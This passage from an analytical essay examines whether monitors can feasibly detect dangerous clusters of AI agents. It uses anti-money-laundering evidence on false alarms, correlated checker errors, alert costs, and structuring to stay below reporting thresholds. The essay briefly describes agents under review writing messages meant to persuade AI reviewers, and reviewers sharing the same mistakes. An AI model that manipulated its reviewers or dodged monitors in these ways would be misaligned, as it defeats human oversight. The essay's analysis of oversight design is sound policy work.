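One remedy is to run a second, different test on every flagged cluster. If this test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, it keeps 90% of the 4.5 dangerous clusters and 1% of the 500 harmless ones. That leaves about 4 correct alerts and 5 false ones, so about 45% of the alerts are correct.

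This result depends heavily on independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate of shared errors is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When both false-positive rates are 1%, this equals 0.01% plus ρ times 0.99%. The table below applies the formula to the 50,000 clusters, with the same correlation for missed cases.

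| Correlation between errors | Harmless clusters that both tests flag | Dangerous clusters that both tests flag | Share correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 | 4.1 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 4.1 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 54 | 4.1 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 153 | 4.2 | 3% |
| 1 | 500 | 4.5 | 0.9% |

A correlation of 0.01 doubles the number of false alerts. Gorbett and colleagues measured much higher correlations when pairs of language models judged the same false statements. Using one method of reading the models' internal states, they found an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. They consider correlation less important than each model's own error rate, since it explained only about half of the shared errors in their data. But their models' error rates were well above 1%. At 1%, a correlation of 0.26 adds about 26 times as many shared errors as chance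 alone would produce.

Adding more checkers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. Using the best available models may make this worse, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

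Doctors face the same difficulty when they repeat a test. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* considers positive correlation more plausible than independence, and recommends trying low, moderate and high values when nobody has measured it. Overseers of agents should do the same, and would do better to choose a second test that doesn't rely on the graph, because a successful start-up can produce several of the proposed graph signals at once.

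### How rare laundering is in financial data

The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is invented, so the table compares it with the illicit shares in financial datasets. Most of these datasets come from simulators. *AMLNet* (2025), for example, produced about 1.1 million payments, of which 1,745 were laundering. Figures from real banks are rare, but Altman and colleagues cite a study of 180 million payments at a major Italian bank. The study found 855 laundering schemes of two particular shapes, which Altman and colleagues convert to about 1 payment in 21,000. The last column shows how often, at each base rate, an alert would be right if the monitor had a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate.

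| Data | What researchers counted | Illicit share | Alerts that would be right |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Elliptic2 (Bellei and colleagues) | Labelled Bitcoin subgraphs | 2.3% | 68% |
| *AMLgentex* | Simulated accounts | 1.85% | 63% |
| *AMLNet* | Simulated payments | 0.16% | 13% |
| AMLworld, large set with less laundering (Altman and colleagues) | Simulated payments | 0.06% | 5% |
| Italian bank (cited by Altman and colleagues) | Real payments in two patterns | 0.005% | 0.4% |

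So two-thirds of the same monitor's alerts could be right, or fewer than one in 200. None of these figures measures how common laundering is. The designers of a simulator choose its illicit share, Elliptic2 covers only subgraphs that a company could label, and the Italian figure leaves out every other form of laundering. Still, a detector that looks accurate on a dataset where 2% of cases are illicit may be nearly useless where 1 in 10,000 are.

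The base rate also depends on the unit being counted. A laundering account usually makes legitimate payments too, so Deprez and colleagues had to choose what share of an account's payments must be illicit before the account is classed as laundering. With many of their cut-offs, fewer than 0.1% of accounts qualified. An overseer of agents must similarly choose whether to count agents, clusters or clusters per day, and has to use the same unit for the base rate and the error rates.

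### Too many possible groups

Monitoring groups of agents requires far more checks than monitoring individual bank accounts, because a million agents can form vastly more than a million groups. Even 1,000 agents can form about 8.25 trillion different sets of five. A monitor with the 0.009% false-positive rate from the cluster example would flag about 740 million of them. Many of these sets would overlap, since a single harmless group of ten agents contains 252 sets of five, but the list would still be too long for any overseer to review.

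A search that makes enough comparisons will find striking patterns even in random data, which statisticians call the multiple-comparisons problem. *Mining of Massive Datasets*, a textbook by Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, gives an example about plotters who meet at hotels. A billion people each spend one day in 100 at one of 100,000 hotels, chosen at random. An investigator with 1,000 days of records looks for pairs of people who were at the same hotel on two different days.

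The chance that two particular people are at the same hotel on a particular day is one in a billion, and the chance that this happens on two particular days is one in a billion billion. But there are about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of people and 5 × 10⁵ pairs of days. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 250,000 pairs who look suspicious but are innocent. If there were also ten pairs of real plotters, the police would have to investigate all the innocent pairs as well to find them.

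Leskovec and colleagues recommend calculating how many matches random data would produce before starting a search. If that number is much larger than the number of real cases, almost everything the search finds will be a coincidence. A narrower definition of a match can solve the problem. Requiring three shared hotel days instead of two would reduce the expected number of coincidental pairs to about 0.08, but the search would miss plotters who met only twice.

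The cluster example keeps the arithmetic manageable by examining only 50,000 stable clusters, but this misses any dangerous group that never forms a stable cluster. The overseer also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a program selected the clusters because their members interact a lot, frequent interaction within them is no further sign of danger. Checking 50,000 clusters every day for a year also means about 18 million checks. A false-positive rate of 0.009% per check would then produce about 1,600 false alerts, though some would be repeat alerts for the same cluster.

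### What zero confirmed cases can show

Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous concentrations, because nobody has confirmed that any case, including the Hugging Face attack, meets the full definition. Even with a confirmed case, estimating the base rate would require a count of comparable groups that turned out to be harmless.

An overseer could start by testing a random sample of *n* clusters. Suppose it finds no dangerous ones. If a share *p* of all clusters were dangerous, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

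If an overseer tested 1,000 clusters and found nothing, the limit would be 0.3%, so there could still be 150 dangerous clusters among the 50,000. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the overseer would need to test 30,000 clusters, or about 22,500 after allowing for there being only 50,000 in total.

The rule assumes that the test never misses a dangerous capability. If a test reveals the capability in only half the clusters that have it, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. Clusters that an overseer has watched but not tested don't count towards *n*. The limit also doesn't apply to next year's agents, or to clusters whose owners refused testing and may well have something to hide.

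The upper limit is easy to misuse as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show why in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, using the case of Smith's newborn daughter. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder she tested positive for affects about 1 baby in 250,000. Estimating the false-positive rate as zero, because no false positives had occurred, would make her certain to have the disorder. Using the "conservative" upper limit of 3 in 13,000 gives her a 1.8% chance of having it. Winkler and colleagues combined the screening record with what experts knew about the test, estimated the false-positive rate at 1 in 14,000, and arrived at a 5.3% chance, almost three times as high.

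An overseer whose monitor raises its first alert after running for a long time would be in a similar position, but without even a rough base rate like the one known for the disorder.

### Harmless groups that look dangerous

False alerts would probably fall mostly on the most capable harmless clusters, not at random as the examples so far assume. Suppose 1% of the 50,000 clusters are skilled, well-organised teams doing legitimate work. A monitor that is good at detecting capable teams will flag most of these 500 clusters, and measuring capability more accurately won't prevent that. A false-positive rate of 0.009% would be possible only if the network had no more than four or five such teams, or if the monitor could also detect what they were working on.

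Nobody seems to have counted such teams, but the known agent projects of 2026 suggest that they are not extremely rare. The agents in AI Village cooperated for a long time, which could look like a warning sign but was harmless. A monitor that flagged OpenAI's cybersecurity project on its first day, before the attack on Hugging Face, would have flagged an authorised test.

As with the security company's agents, whether such alerts are false depends on whether the overseer is looking for dangerous capability or for misuse. The base rate also depends on that choice. It may be considerably higher than 1 in 10,000 for capability, and it is lower for misuse. An overseer can't use the higher base rate to defend the monitor and then treat every flagged group as suspected of misuse.

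### Ranking clusters and narrowing the search

A monitor could rank clusters instead of flagging them, so that investigators can start at the top and stop when they run out of time. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) evaluates detectors this way because only about 0.1% of the payments it studies are laundering. Its measures include the share of laundering found within a fixed percentage of payments with the highest scores, and the share found when the threshold is set so that 90% of alerts are correct.

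Ranking is sensible, and it makes a low share of correct alerts look less bad. If an overseer can test 50 clusters and four of the five dangerous ones are in the top 50, only 8% of the tests find a dangerous cluster, but the overseer finds most of them by testing a thousandth of the network. This still requires a false-positive rate of under 0.1%, because the monitor can place no more than 46 harmless clusters above the fourth dangerous one. The Rwandan study also sets its 90% threshold using payments already labelled as laundering or legitimate. An overseer of agents has no such labels, so it could rank clusters but wouldn't know how far down the list to test.

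Another response is to raise the base rate by searching only a higher-risk group. Govind Nair's *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* (INFORMS, 2025) recommends that banks divide customers into similar groups and estimate the risk in each, because the same alert is more likely to be correct for a customer who was already high-risk. Suppose only 2,000 of the 50,000 clusters have access to advanced hacking tools, and these include four of the five dangerous ones. The base rate among them is 0.2%, twenty times higher. The original monitor would raise about 20 false alerts and 3.6 correct ones, so 15% of its alerts would be correct instead of 0.9%.

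This is probably the most useful of the replies, but it lowers the overall detection rate from 90% to 72%, because the fifth dangerous cluster is no longer in the search. The overseer also needs a reason to think that hacking tools indicate danger. With no confirmed cases, that reason has to come from knowledge of the task rather than from data.

### When the harm is extreme

Supporters of monitoring can also accept that nearly all alerts will be false and argue that the harm is bad enough to justify them. Let *q* be the chance that an alert is right and *L* the expected harm from a dangerous cluster if nobody intervenes, allowing for the chance that it never uses its capability. Let *r* be the share of that harm that a response prevents, and *c* the average cost of responding to an alert, including the cost to harmless groups. A response is worthwhile if

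*q* × *r* × *L* > *c*

This is the same as responding whenever *q* exceeds *c*/(*rL*). Nair similarly suggests that a bank report a case when the probability of real suspicion exceeds a threshold set by its risk tolerance.

Suppose that *L* is $1 billion, *r* is 50%, and the response is a direct test of the cluster that costs $20,000 (all invented figures). With *q* at 0.9%, each test prevents about $4.5 million of expected harm, more than 200 times its cost. Testing would still be worthwhile at a much lower base rate than assumed, down to about 1 in 2 million. When a response is cheap, then, extreme potential harm can justify it despite the false alarms.

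High stakes alone don't justify an expensive response to an alert. Shutting the cluster down costs $10 million on average, which is more than the $4.5 million expected benefit of doing so on the same alert. But if an independent second test raises *q* to 45%, the expected benefit rises to about $220 million and the shutdown is easily worthwhile. Anyone who argues that the stakes justify acting on alerts therefore has to specify the action.

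The choice of base rate can also reverse the decision. Suppose an overseer has tested 1,000 clusters, found nothing, and uses the upper limit of 0.3% as its base rate to be safe. Then *q* becomes 21%, and shutting down every flagged cluster seems to make sense. But if the base rate is the original 1 in 10,000, which fits the same evidence, that policy would shut down about 500 harmless clusters to stop four or five dangerous ones. As Winkler and colleagues argue, a decision should weigh all plausible values by how likely they are, rather than use only the worst one.

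The inequality also doesn't show that the monitor is needed. A random cluster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, so testing it prevents $50,000 of expected harm for $20,000. On these figures, the overseer could justify testing all 50,000 clusters without a monitor. That would cost $1 billion, compared with about $10 million for testing only the flagged clusters, and would find on average 0.5 more dangerous clusters. The monitor is the better choice if the expected harm from each dangerous cluster is below about $4 billion. Above that, testing every cluster is worth the extra cost if enough testers are available.

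## False alarms and the cost of investigating them

The number of testers an overseer needs depends on how many alerts the monitor raises and how long each one takes to resolve. Banks have decades of experience with both. Their records also show what happens after investigators decide an alert is real, which matters just as much for premise 3.

### How alerts turn into reports

The most detailed public figures come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 US banks by their trade association. In 2017, these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that keep track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. At these rates, 1,000 alerts would lead to about 40 reports, and law enforcement would follow up on one or two of them. This estimate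 is rough because a bank can combine several alerts in one report, or file a report without any alert when an employee notices something.

Focusing on high-risk customers helped less than one might hope. The banks had rated about 2.36 million customers as high-risk, but a median of roughly 6% of them were the subject of a report and 0.3% the subject of an inquiry.

The share of alerts that lead to a report, which the industry calls the conversion rate, varies by type of business. Redhead cites figures from the consultancy EY of 14% for retail banking, 5% for corporate customers, 1% for wealth management and 0.2% for capital markets. EY (2018) found that conversion rates had not improved since 2014. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50 to 60% of alerts raised by staff lead to a report, because employees check for innocent explanations first. Employees see too few of a bank's transactions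 to replace monitoring software, but an overseer of agents should probably make it easy for users and operators to report odd behaviour.

The 19 banks employed over 14,000 people on this work and spent about $2.4 billion. If all the money had gone on alerts, each would have cost $150, but banks have other duties, such as checking customers' identities. regreport.info's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020) describes a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) study of 11 institutions. On average, 28% of their compliance costs went on reporting, which covers routine reports of large cash transactions as well as reports of suspicious activity. At that share, the 19 banks would have spent about $42 per alert, $1,050 per suspicious activity report and $26,000 per report that led to an inquiry. The true figures could easily be quite different, since GAO studied other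 institutions and its 28% includes the routine reports.

The number of suspicious activity reports keeps growing. *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the US financial intelligence unit FinCEN, gives a total of 4.8 million, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) also reports an increase, but gives only 4.1 million for the calendar year. The three-month difference in dates is too small to explain the gap.

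### Where the 95% figure comes from

People in the industry often say that 95% of alerts are false. The figure doesn't seem to come from any single study. Redhead's range of 70 to 95% is based on four reports by consultancies, the oldest from 2010, and his interviewees most often quoted 80 to 90%. PwC's *Productivity process excellence in financial crime compliance* gives a higher average, of 90 to 99%. Consultancies that help banks reduce false alarms have some interest in reporting a high number.

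The Bank Policy Institute's survey is a better check on the 95% figure because it counts both alerts and reports. If each report came from one alert, 96% of alerts led to no report. So for large US banks, 95% is about right as the share of alerts that investigators decide not to report.

But this isn't the share of alerts that concern innocent customers, because investigators rarely find out whether they were right. As one of them told Redhead, "launderers don't leave a calling card." They must have closed some alerts about real laundering and filed many reports about people who had done nothing wrong. Alerts they refer to the know-your-customer team are neither false alarms nor reports.

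### What the authorities do with the reports

It is even harder to say how many reports are useful, because the agencies that receive them mostly don't track this. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) quotes GAO's finding that law enforcement agencies "largely do not collect such data". GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that no comprehensive government-wide figures exist on how illicit finance investigations end.

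Some partial measures exist. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, and his own later interviews with former senior law enforcement officials. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) counted how many of those reports anyone had opened. IRS (2026), a release from the US tax agency, counts how many of the agency's criminal investigations involved a report of either kind.

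| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Suspicious transaction reports in the EU with immediate investigative value | 10% | Europol, cited by Redhead |
| Suspicious transaction reports of immediate use, as estimated by former officials | 1–2% | Redhead |
| US cash reports that law enforcement opened in FinCEN's portal, 2014–2023 | 5.4% | GAO |
| US criminal tax investigations that began with a report, 2025 | 11.7% | IRS |
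| US criminal tax investigations whose main subject had a report on file, 2025 | 89% | IRS |

These figures are compatible, just as most books in a library may go unread in a given year even though most students borrow one. Supporters of mass reporting argue along these lines that a report may be useless when it arrives but valuable three years later, when a detective searches for a name and finds an account they didn't know about. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its archive in fiscal 2025, and the tax agency's investigators searched it in 94% of their cases. The FBI found links to reports in 39% of its active investigations into complex financial crime and 15% of those into international terrorism.

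The archive clearly has some value, since investigators keep using it and some cases start there. Critics tend to misdescribe this value more than they understate it. Cato Institute (2026), for example, gives 11.7% as the share of tax investigations that began with a suspicious activity report. In FinCEN's breakdown, 11.7% is the share that began with a report of any type, and about 10% began with a suspicious activity report.

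The 89% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. US businesses and banks file more than 21 million cash reports a year, so many people who run a shop or restaurant have a report on file. Showing that the reports helped would require comparing cases with and without them. User surveys aren't conclusive either. In FinCEN's latest one, 91% of respondents who search the archive found it valuable, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit what the survey can show. GAO found response rates of 2 to 10% in the surveys from 2018 to 2022.

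For AI agents, the archive argument supports keeping a log more than it supports raising alerts. Banks' reports are useful to search partly because they gather information otherwise scattered across thousands of institutions. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, a central log would already hold every transaction, and an investigator could search it whether or not a monitor had flagged anyone. An archive is also most useful once there is a crime or a suspect, but monitoring for dangerous capability is meant to find it before anyone uses it.

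### Why more reports can carry less information

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts models how pressure on banks to report can make their reports worthless. A bank handles a single transfer, which is laundering with probability α. The bank can spend *m* on monitoring to get a signal, high or low, that is correct with probability δ. It can then file a report, which costs *c*. The government sees whether there is a report, but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate. If it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank *F*. It never fines a bank for reporting a harmless transfer.

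Suppose that 1% of transfers are laundering (α), the bank's signal is correct 90% of the time (δ), monitoring costs $10 and a report costs $50. These figures are all invented. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a transfer is laundering is 8.3% if its signal is high and 0.11% if it is low. If the bank reports only high signals, the government should investigate reported transfers about 74 times as hard as the others. If it uncovers the truth about 74% of reported transfers and 1% of the others, it catches about 67% of laundering.

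Now consider a bank that has received a low signal. It saves $50 by staying silent, but it risks a fine if the signal was wrong. It will file a report anyway if

β₀ × *I*₀ × *F* > *c*

where β₀ is the chance that a low-signal transfer is laundering (0.11%) and *I*₀ is the chance that the government uncovers the truth about an unreported transfer (1%). With these numbers, any fine above about $4.5 million is enough. The bank then reports every transfer, and a reported transfer is no more likely than any other to be laundering. Since a report no longer means anything, the government can't justify investigating each one so hard. In this example, it catches only 9% of laundering, the same as if there were no reports at all, and the bank has spent $60 on every transfer for nothing.

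Fines can also be too low to get a bank to pay for monitoring. Here the reports are informative if the fine is between about $170,000 and $4.5 million. Takáts concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will put more effort into investigating more harmful crimes anyway, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be fined.

Cheap reporting makes the problem worse. If software cut the cost of a report from $50 to $1 while monitoring still cost $10, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything. Takáts therefore suggests charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could pay back to the industry as a whole.

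### Whether banks really cry wolf

Banks say they file reports defensively. Baer (2017) told Congress that compliance officers have "powerful incentives" to file as many reports as possible, because a report protects the bank if the customer later turns out to be a criminal. The Wolfsberg Group's *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, from an association of large banks, describes banks gradually lowering their threshold for filing. Banks would save money under looser rules, so these accounts aren't enough evidence on their own.

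The US record up to 2004 fits the model. Takáts found that fines rose steeply and that the number of reports filed by depository institutions grew by about 45,000 a year after 2001, up from about 20,000 a year before. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell. But prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and the comparison assumes that the amount of laundering stayed the same, which nobody can measure.

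Two studies of Italy reached different conclusions. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with similar banks that were not inspected. Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports. Reports that the Italian financial intelligence unit rated important rose about as much as those it rated unimportant, so average quality stayed the same. Most of the effect came from inspections that ended in a reprimand or stronger action. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) studied the years after a 2009 reform that asked banks to use more judgment, and concluded that wrong reports probably increased while missed cases fell.

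Both results are compatible with Takáts's model, in which pressure first improves reporting and later ruins it. Italy may have been at the stage where pressure still helps. Gara and colleagues' study is the stronger evidence on the effects of pressure, because it has a comparison group and ratings of individual reports. It shows that banks can file more reports without the reports getting worse, at least under moderate pressure. After an inspection, the banks rated more of their reports as high-risk, but the intelligence unit's ratings did not clearly shift in the same way. The banks may have been trying to look more diligent.

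### Harm to people wrongly flagged

Takáts mentions that Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, was once falsely reported for money laundering. Someone less prominent would probably never find out. Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs* explains that US banks may talk to a customer about suspected fraud but may not reveal that they have filed a report, so the customer has no chance to correct it.

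The report stays in an archive that 464 US agencies can search. FedScoop reports that the Treasury's inspector general found FinCEN had not met several data-protection requirements in managing the archive. Reports can also leak, and in 2020 BuzzFeed News and other news organisations published an investigation based on a huge collection of them.

Often the more immediate harm is that the bank closes the account, which it may do even if it thinks the customer is probably innocent. If a customer brings in $100 of profit a year and sets off three alerts that cost $42 each to review, the bank loses money by keeping the account. The same reasoning can lead banks to drop whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer firms or charities that work in war zones, a practice called de-risking. These customers lose access to banking because of what similar customers might do, and the figures for alerts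 and reports don't include their losses.

### Automated triage

Handling accounts for over 90% of the cost of a typical alert, according to a specialist at a software vendor whom Redhead consulted. Banks have therefore tried to use machine learning to decide which alerts are worth investigating. Good measurements of the results are rare. Redhead reviewed these efforts in 2021 and described the early evidence as "limited and anecdotal", though broadly positive.

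Any bank can reduce false alarms by raising its alert threshold, so the large reductions that vendors advertise are impressive only if the software still finds as much laundering as before. Lim and colleagues' strong results on real payments don't show this, because their method was predicting flags that already existed. As a partial check, the Wolfsberg Group suggests looking at cases that came from other sources, such as front-line staff, and counting how many the software missed.

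Software can also close low-ranked alerts without human review, but the bank then needs to know what it is missing. Suppose software had closed 90% of the 16 million alerts, and investigators checked a random 500 of those and found nothing suspicious. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the closed alerts, or about 86,000, could still be suspicious. Checking 50,000 and still finding nothing would lower that limit to under 900, and would mean reviewing one closed alert in every 288. That seems a reasonable amount of work, but banks have been cautious, partly because regulators have penalised them for limiting alerts to what their staff could handle. The Wolfsberg Group complains that new software is expected to catch every case the old software caught ("No SAR/STR left behind"), which makes it hard to drop rules that produce mostly false alarms.

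### Investigating groups of agents

In the example with 50,000 clusters, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate raised about 500 alerts. Each would take much longer to resolve than a bank's alerts do, because an investigator has to work out what the agents in the cluster can do together, find out who controls them and perhaps test a copy of the cluster. The 14,000 employees at the 19 banks would have had only about an hour and a half for each bank alert, even if they had done nothing else.

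At an assumed 40 hours per alert, 500 alerts take 20,000 hours, or about 11 people working for a year. That is feasible for a single check of the whole network. But clusters change, and if a weekly check raised 500 new alerts each time, the work would take over a million hours a year and almost 600 people. Even with a single check, if the 11 people worked through the alerts in random order, a dangerous cluster would wait about six months on average before anyone looked at it.

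AI reviewers could remove most of this limit, perhaps cutting the queue from a year to a day. As Faisal reported, the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. An overseer could run 500 reviewers at once to read every message, trace the payments, compare the cluster with similar ones and build a test.

But reading more of the record doesn't help when the answer isn't in it. Suppose a cluster is probing a company's network for weaknesses. Whether this is an attack or an authorised test may depend on a contract that only the company and the cluster's owner have. A reviewer can ask them, but then has to wait for an answer and decide whether to believe it. Redhead found that bank investigators have the same difficulty with complex cases, where the missing evidence is often at another bank or in another country.

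It would also be hard to know how good the AI reviewers were. A reviewer that closed 495 of the 500 alerts would look efficient whether or not it had closed the right ones. Faisal's caveat that models still fall short on work that needs judgment and has no answer key applies here. Studies of correlated errors suggest that several reviewers may make the same mistakes, and the agents under review could write messages designed to persuade them. An overseer could plant test clusters whose abilities it knows and count how many the reviewers judge correctly. This would catch a careless reviewer, but it wouldn't show how the reviewers handle kinds of danger the overseer hasn't thought of.

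Takáts's model suggests another risk. AI reviewers can write reports at very little cost, so an owner or platform that faces penalties for missing a dangerous cluster could have them write a long, plausible report on every cluster it hosts. The people who decide what to do would then have more reports than they could assess. This risk depends on the model's assumption that a report contains only a yes or a no. If each report included an honest probability, officials could start with the highest, even if every cluster had a report. However, someone would have to check those probabilities against confirmed cases, and there are hardly any.

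AI reviewers can't settle how much risk justifies interfering with someone's business. A reviewer might estimate that a cluster of agents has a 10% chance of being dangerous, but deciding whether to stop it at 10% means deciding whose losses matter and who should bear them. Somebody has to answer for that decision to the people it affects.

### What it costs to stop a harmless cluster

False reports do fairly little harm to most bank customers because a report doesn't usually stop the payment. BuzzFeed News notes that banks that flag a suspicious transaction are free to process it and profit from it. This can let criminal payments through, but it also protects the many customers who have done nothing wrong. An overseer of AI agents may not be able to let flagged activity continue during a review, because a group of agents that can break into networks could do so long before the review is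 finished.

Stopping every flagged cluster during its review would be very expensive. Suppose a cluster handles invoices and payroll for 2,000 small firms, and each firm loses $500 for every day it is down. A three-day halt would cost the firms $3 million. If all 500 flagged clusters were like this one, halting them would cost $1.5 billion to contain four or five dangerous clusters. Some of the damage would outlast the halt. Agents that stop halfway through a payroll may leave some workers unpaid, and may pay others twice if they restart without a reliable record.

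A narrower restriction would often be better. An overseer could block a cluster from using hacking tools or contacting unfamiliar servers while letting it keep running payroll. This would disrupt a payroll service very little, though it would stop a security company's work completely.

Financial authorities freeze money quickly when they have better evidence than an alert. FinCEN runs a programme that helps victims of online fraud recover stolen funds, often from abroad. In fiscal 2025, the programme received reports of $362.6 million in losses, and foreign partners froze about half of that amount. These cases start with a victim who knows a theft has happened, so false alarms should be much rarer. The equivalent for AI agents would be a complaint from a company under attack, which could justify an immediate halt but would come only after the attack had started.

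Platforms that host agents could also respond to false alarms as banks do, by dropping customers who cause too many. Security researchers would be among the first dropped, since their agents have the skills that monitors are designed to detect. Their clients would then have fewer people looking for weaknesses in their systems, while attackers could move to platforms with no monitor.

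## Structuring, or keeping activity below a reporting threshold

People who stay on a monitored platform can still change their behaviour to avoid attention. Premise 4 of the feasibility claim is that the pattern survives when agents or their principals split up or conceal the activity. In finance, the simplest way to avoid attention is structuring, or splitting activity so that each part stays below a reporting threshold.

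### The $10,000 cash report

The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the Treasury require reports of cash transactions, and the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in 1972. Banks and other financial businesses must report any cash transaction above that amount, with the customer's name, address, occupation and Social Security number. The report doesn't imply wrongdoing.

A separate federal law, 31 U.S.C. § 5324, makes it a crime to structure transactions in order to evade the report. Someone who splits up cash deposits to avoid the report commits the offence even if they earned the money legally, but a restaurant that deposits $9,000 every evening because that is what it took in does not. Their bank records could look the same, so the law depends on purpose. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors also had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal.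 Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now only have to prove that the defendant knew banks must file the report and meant to avoid it.

Financial businesses must also report customers they suspect of structuring. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators said in guidance that this duty applies only when the institution knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the cash report. Transactions near $10,000 do not require a suspicious activity report merely because of their size.

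Nobody can count successful structuring, because it produces no cash report. But Deprez and colleagues cite research that traces smurfing to the Bank Secrecy Act. They also warn that fixed rules are easy to get around once people know how the rules work.

### Adding transactions up

One countermeasure is to count several transactions as one. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that a business must do this if it knows the transactions are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash paid out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. If a customer exchanges $5,000 of foreign currency at one branch and $6,000 at another on the same day, the business reports $11,000.

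This rule covers only a single day and only what the business knows, so the law also imposes a vaguer duty with a lower threshold. Money services businesses, which cash cheques, change currency and send money abroad, must report suspicious transactions or patterns that add up to at least $2,000.

GAO found that the rules for adding up transactions sometimes confused the businesses that had to apply them. Some law enforcement agencies also said that large combined reports about unrelated people were not useful to them.

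### The $200 order on the Mexican border

Regulators can also respond by lowering the threshold. In 1988, Congress let the Treasury order businesses in a particular area to report smaller transactions for a limited time, because launderers were keeping transactions under $10,000. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026), the Treasury expected to send these orders only to the businesses concerned and keep them out of the public record, since criminals who heard about a lower threshold would go to another branch. The Southern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) gives examples from 1996 and 1997, when FinCEN targeted New York money remitters it already suspected of laundering.

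FinCEN's *Issuance of a Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Additional Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (March 2025) was much broader. It required every money services business in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas, where over a million people lived, to report cash transactions above $200. The order targeted drug cartels' finances, and FinCEN hoped it would produce new leads and identify more people connected with existing cases. FinCEN published the order a month before it took effect. It also didn't require businesses to add transactions together when applying the $200 threshold, though it encouraged them to report anyone who seemed to be evading it.

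Novedades y Servicios, a San Diego shop that usually has one person on duty, had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000. The order covered at least 99% of its transactions. At 25 minutes per report, the shop expected 14 to 17 extra hours of paperwork a day. Even with software that cut the time to four minutes, it expected almost five hours. These estimates are rough, since the first implies about 40 reports a day and the second over 70. But one person could hardly manage either workload while serving customers.

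The order applied to the shop for only about a week before a court suspended it. The owner said that in that week she lost 50 to 60% of the in-store customers she told about the new rules, because they were afraid of ending up on a list of criminals. Some planned to use shops in other ZIP codes, and one said that a competitor outside the area had called to invite him over. A similar shop was five minutes' drive away. The owner was suing the government, so she had a reason to report large losses, but other businesses described similar losses and the government conceded that there was evidence of harm.

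This is good evidence that people respond to thresholds, and many of them were probably ordinary customers. If they would go elsewhere to avoid a form, a cartel presumably would too. The order may therefore have collected a lot of information about people who had nothing to hide and rather little about its targets.

The benefits of the $200 threshold are harder to establish. *FinCEN Announces Enforcement Initiative for MSBs Along the Southwest Border* (Greene) describes action against more than 100 border businesses after FinCEN reviewed over a million cash reports and 87,000 suspicious activity reports. Those totals don't show how much the threshold contributed.

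The California court blocked the order throughout its district in May 2025, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in July 2026 by two votes to one. The majority held that the order was probably a general rule, which FinCEN could not issue without first asking for public comment, and that FinCEN had not considered the cost of compliance. The dissenting judge thought the shop had not proved irreparable harm. In *Texas Association of Money Services* (2025), a federal court in Texas found that the order probably also violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Papers, Please!'s *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026) reported that the government's appeal in the Texas case was still pending on 1 September, and that the California courts had considered only the rights of the businesses, not those of their customers.

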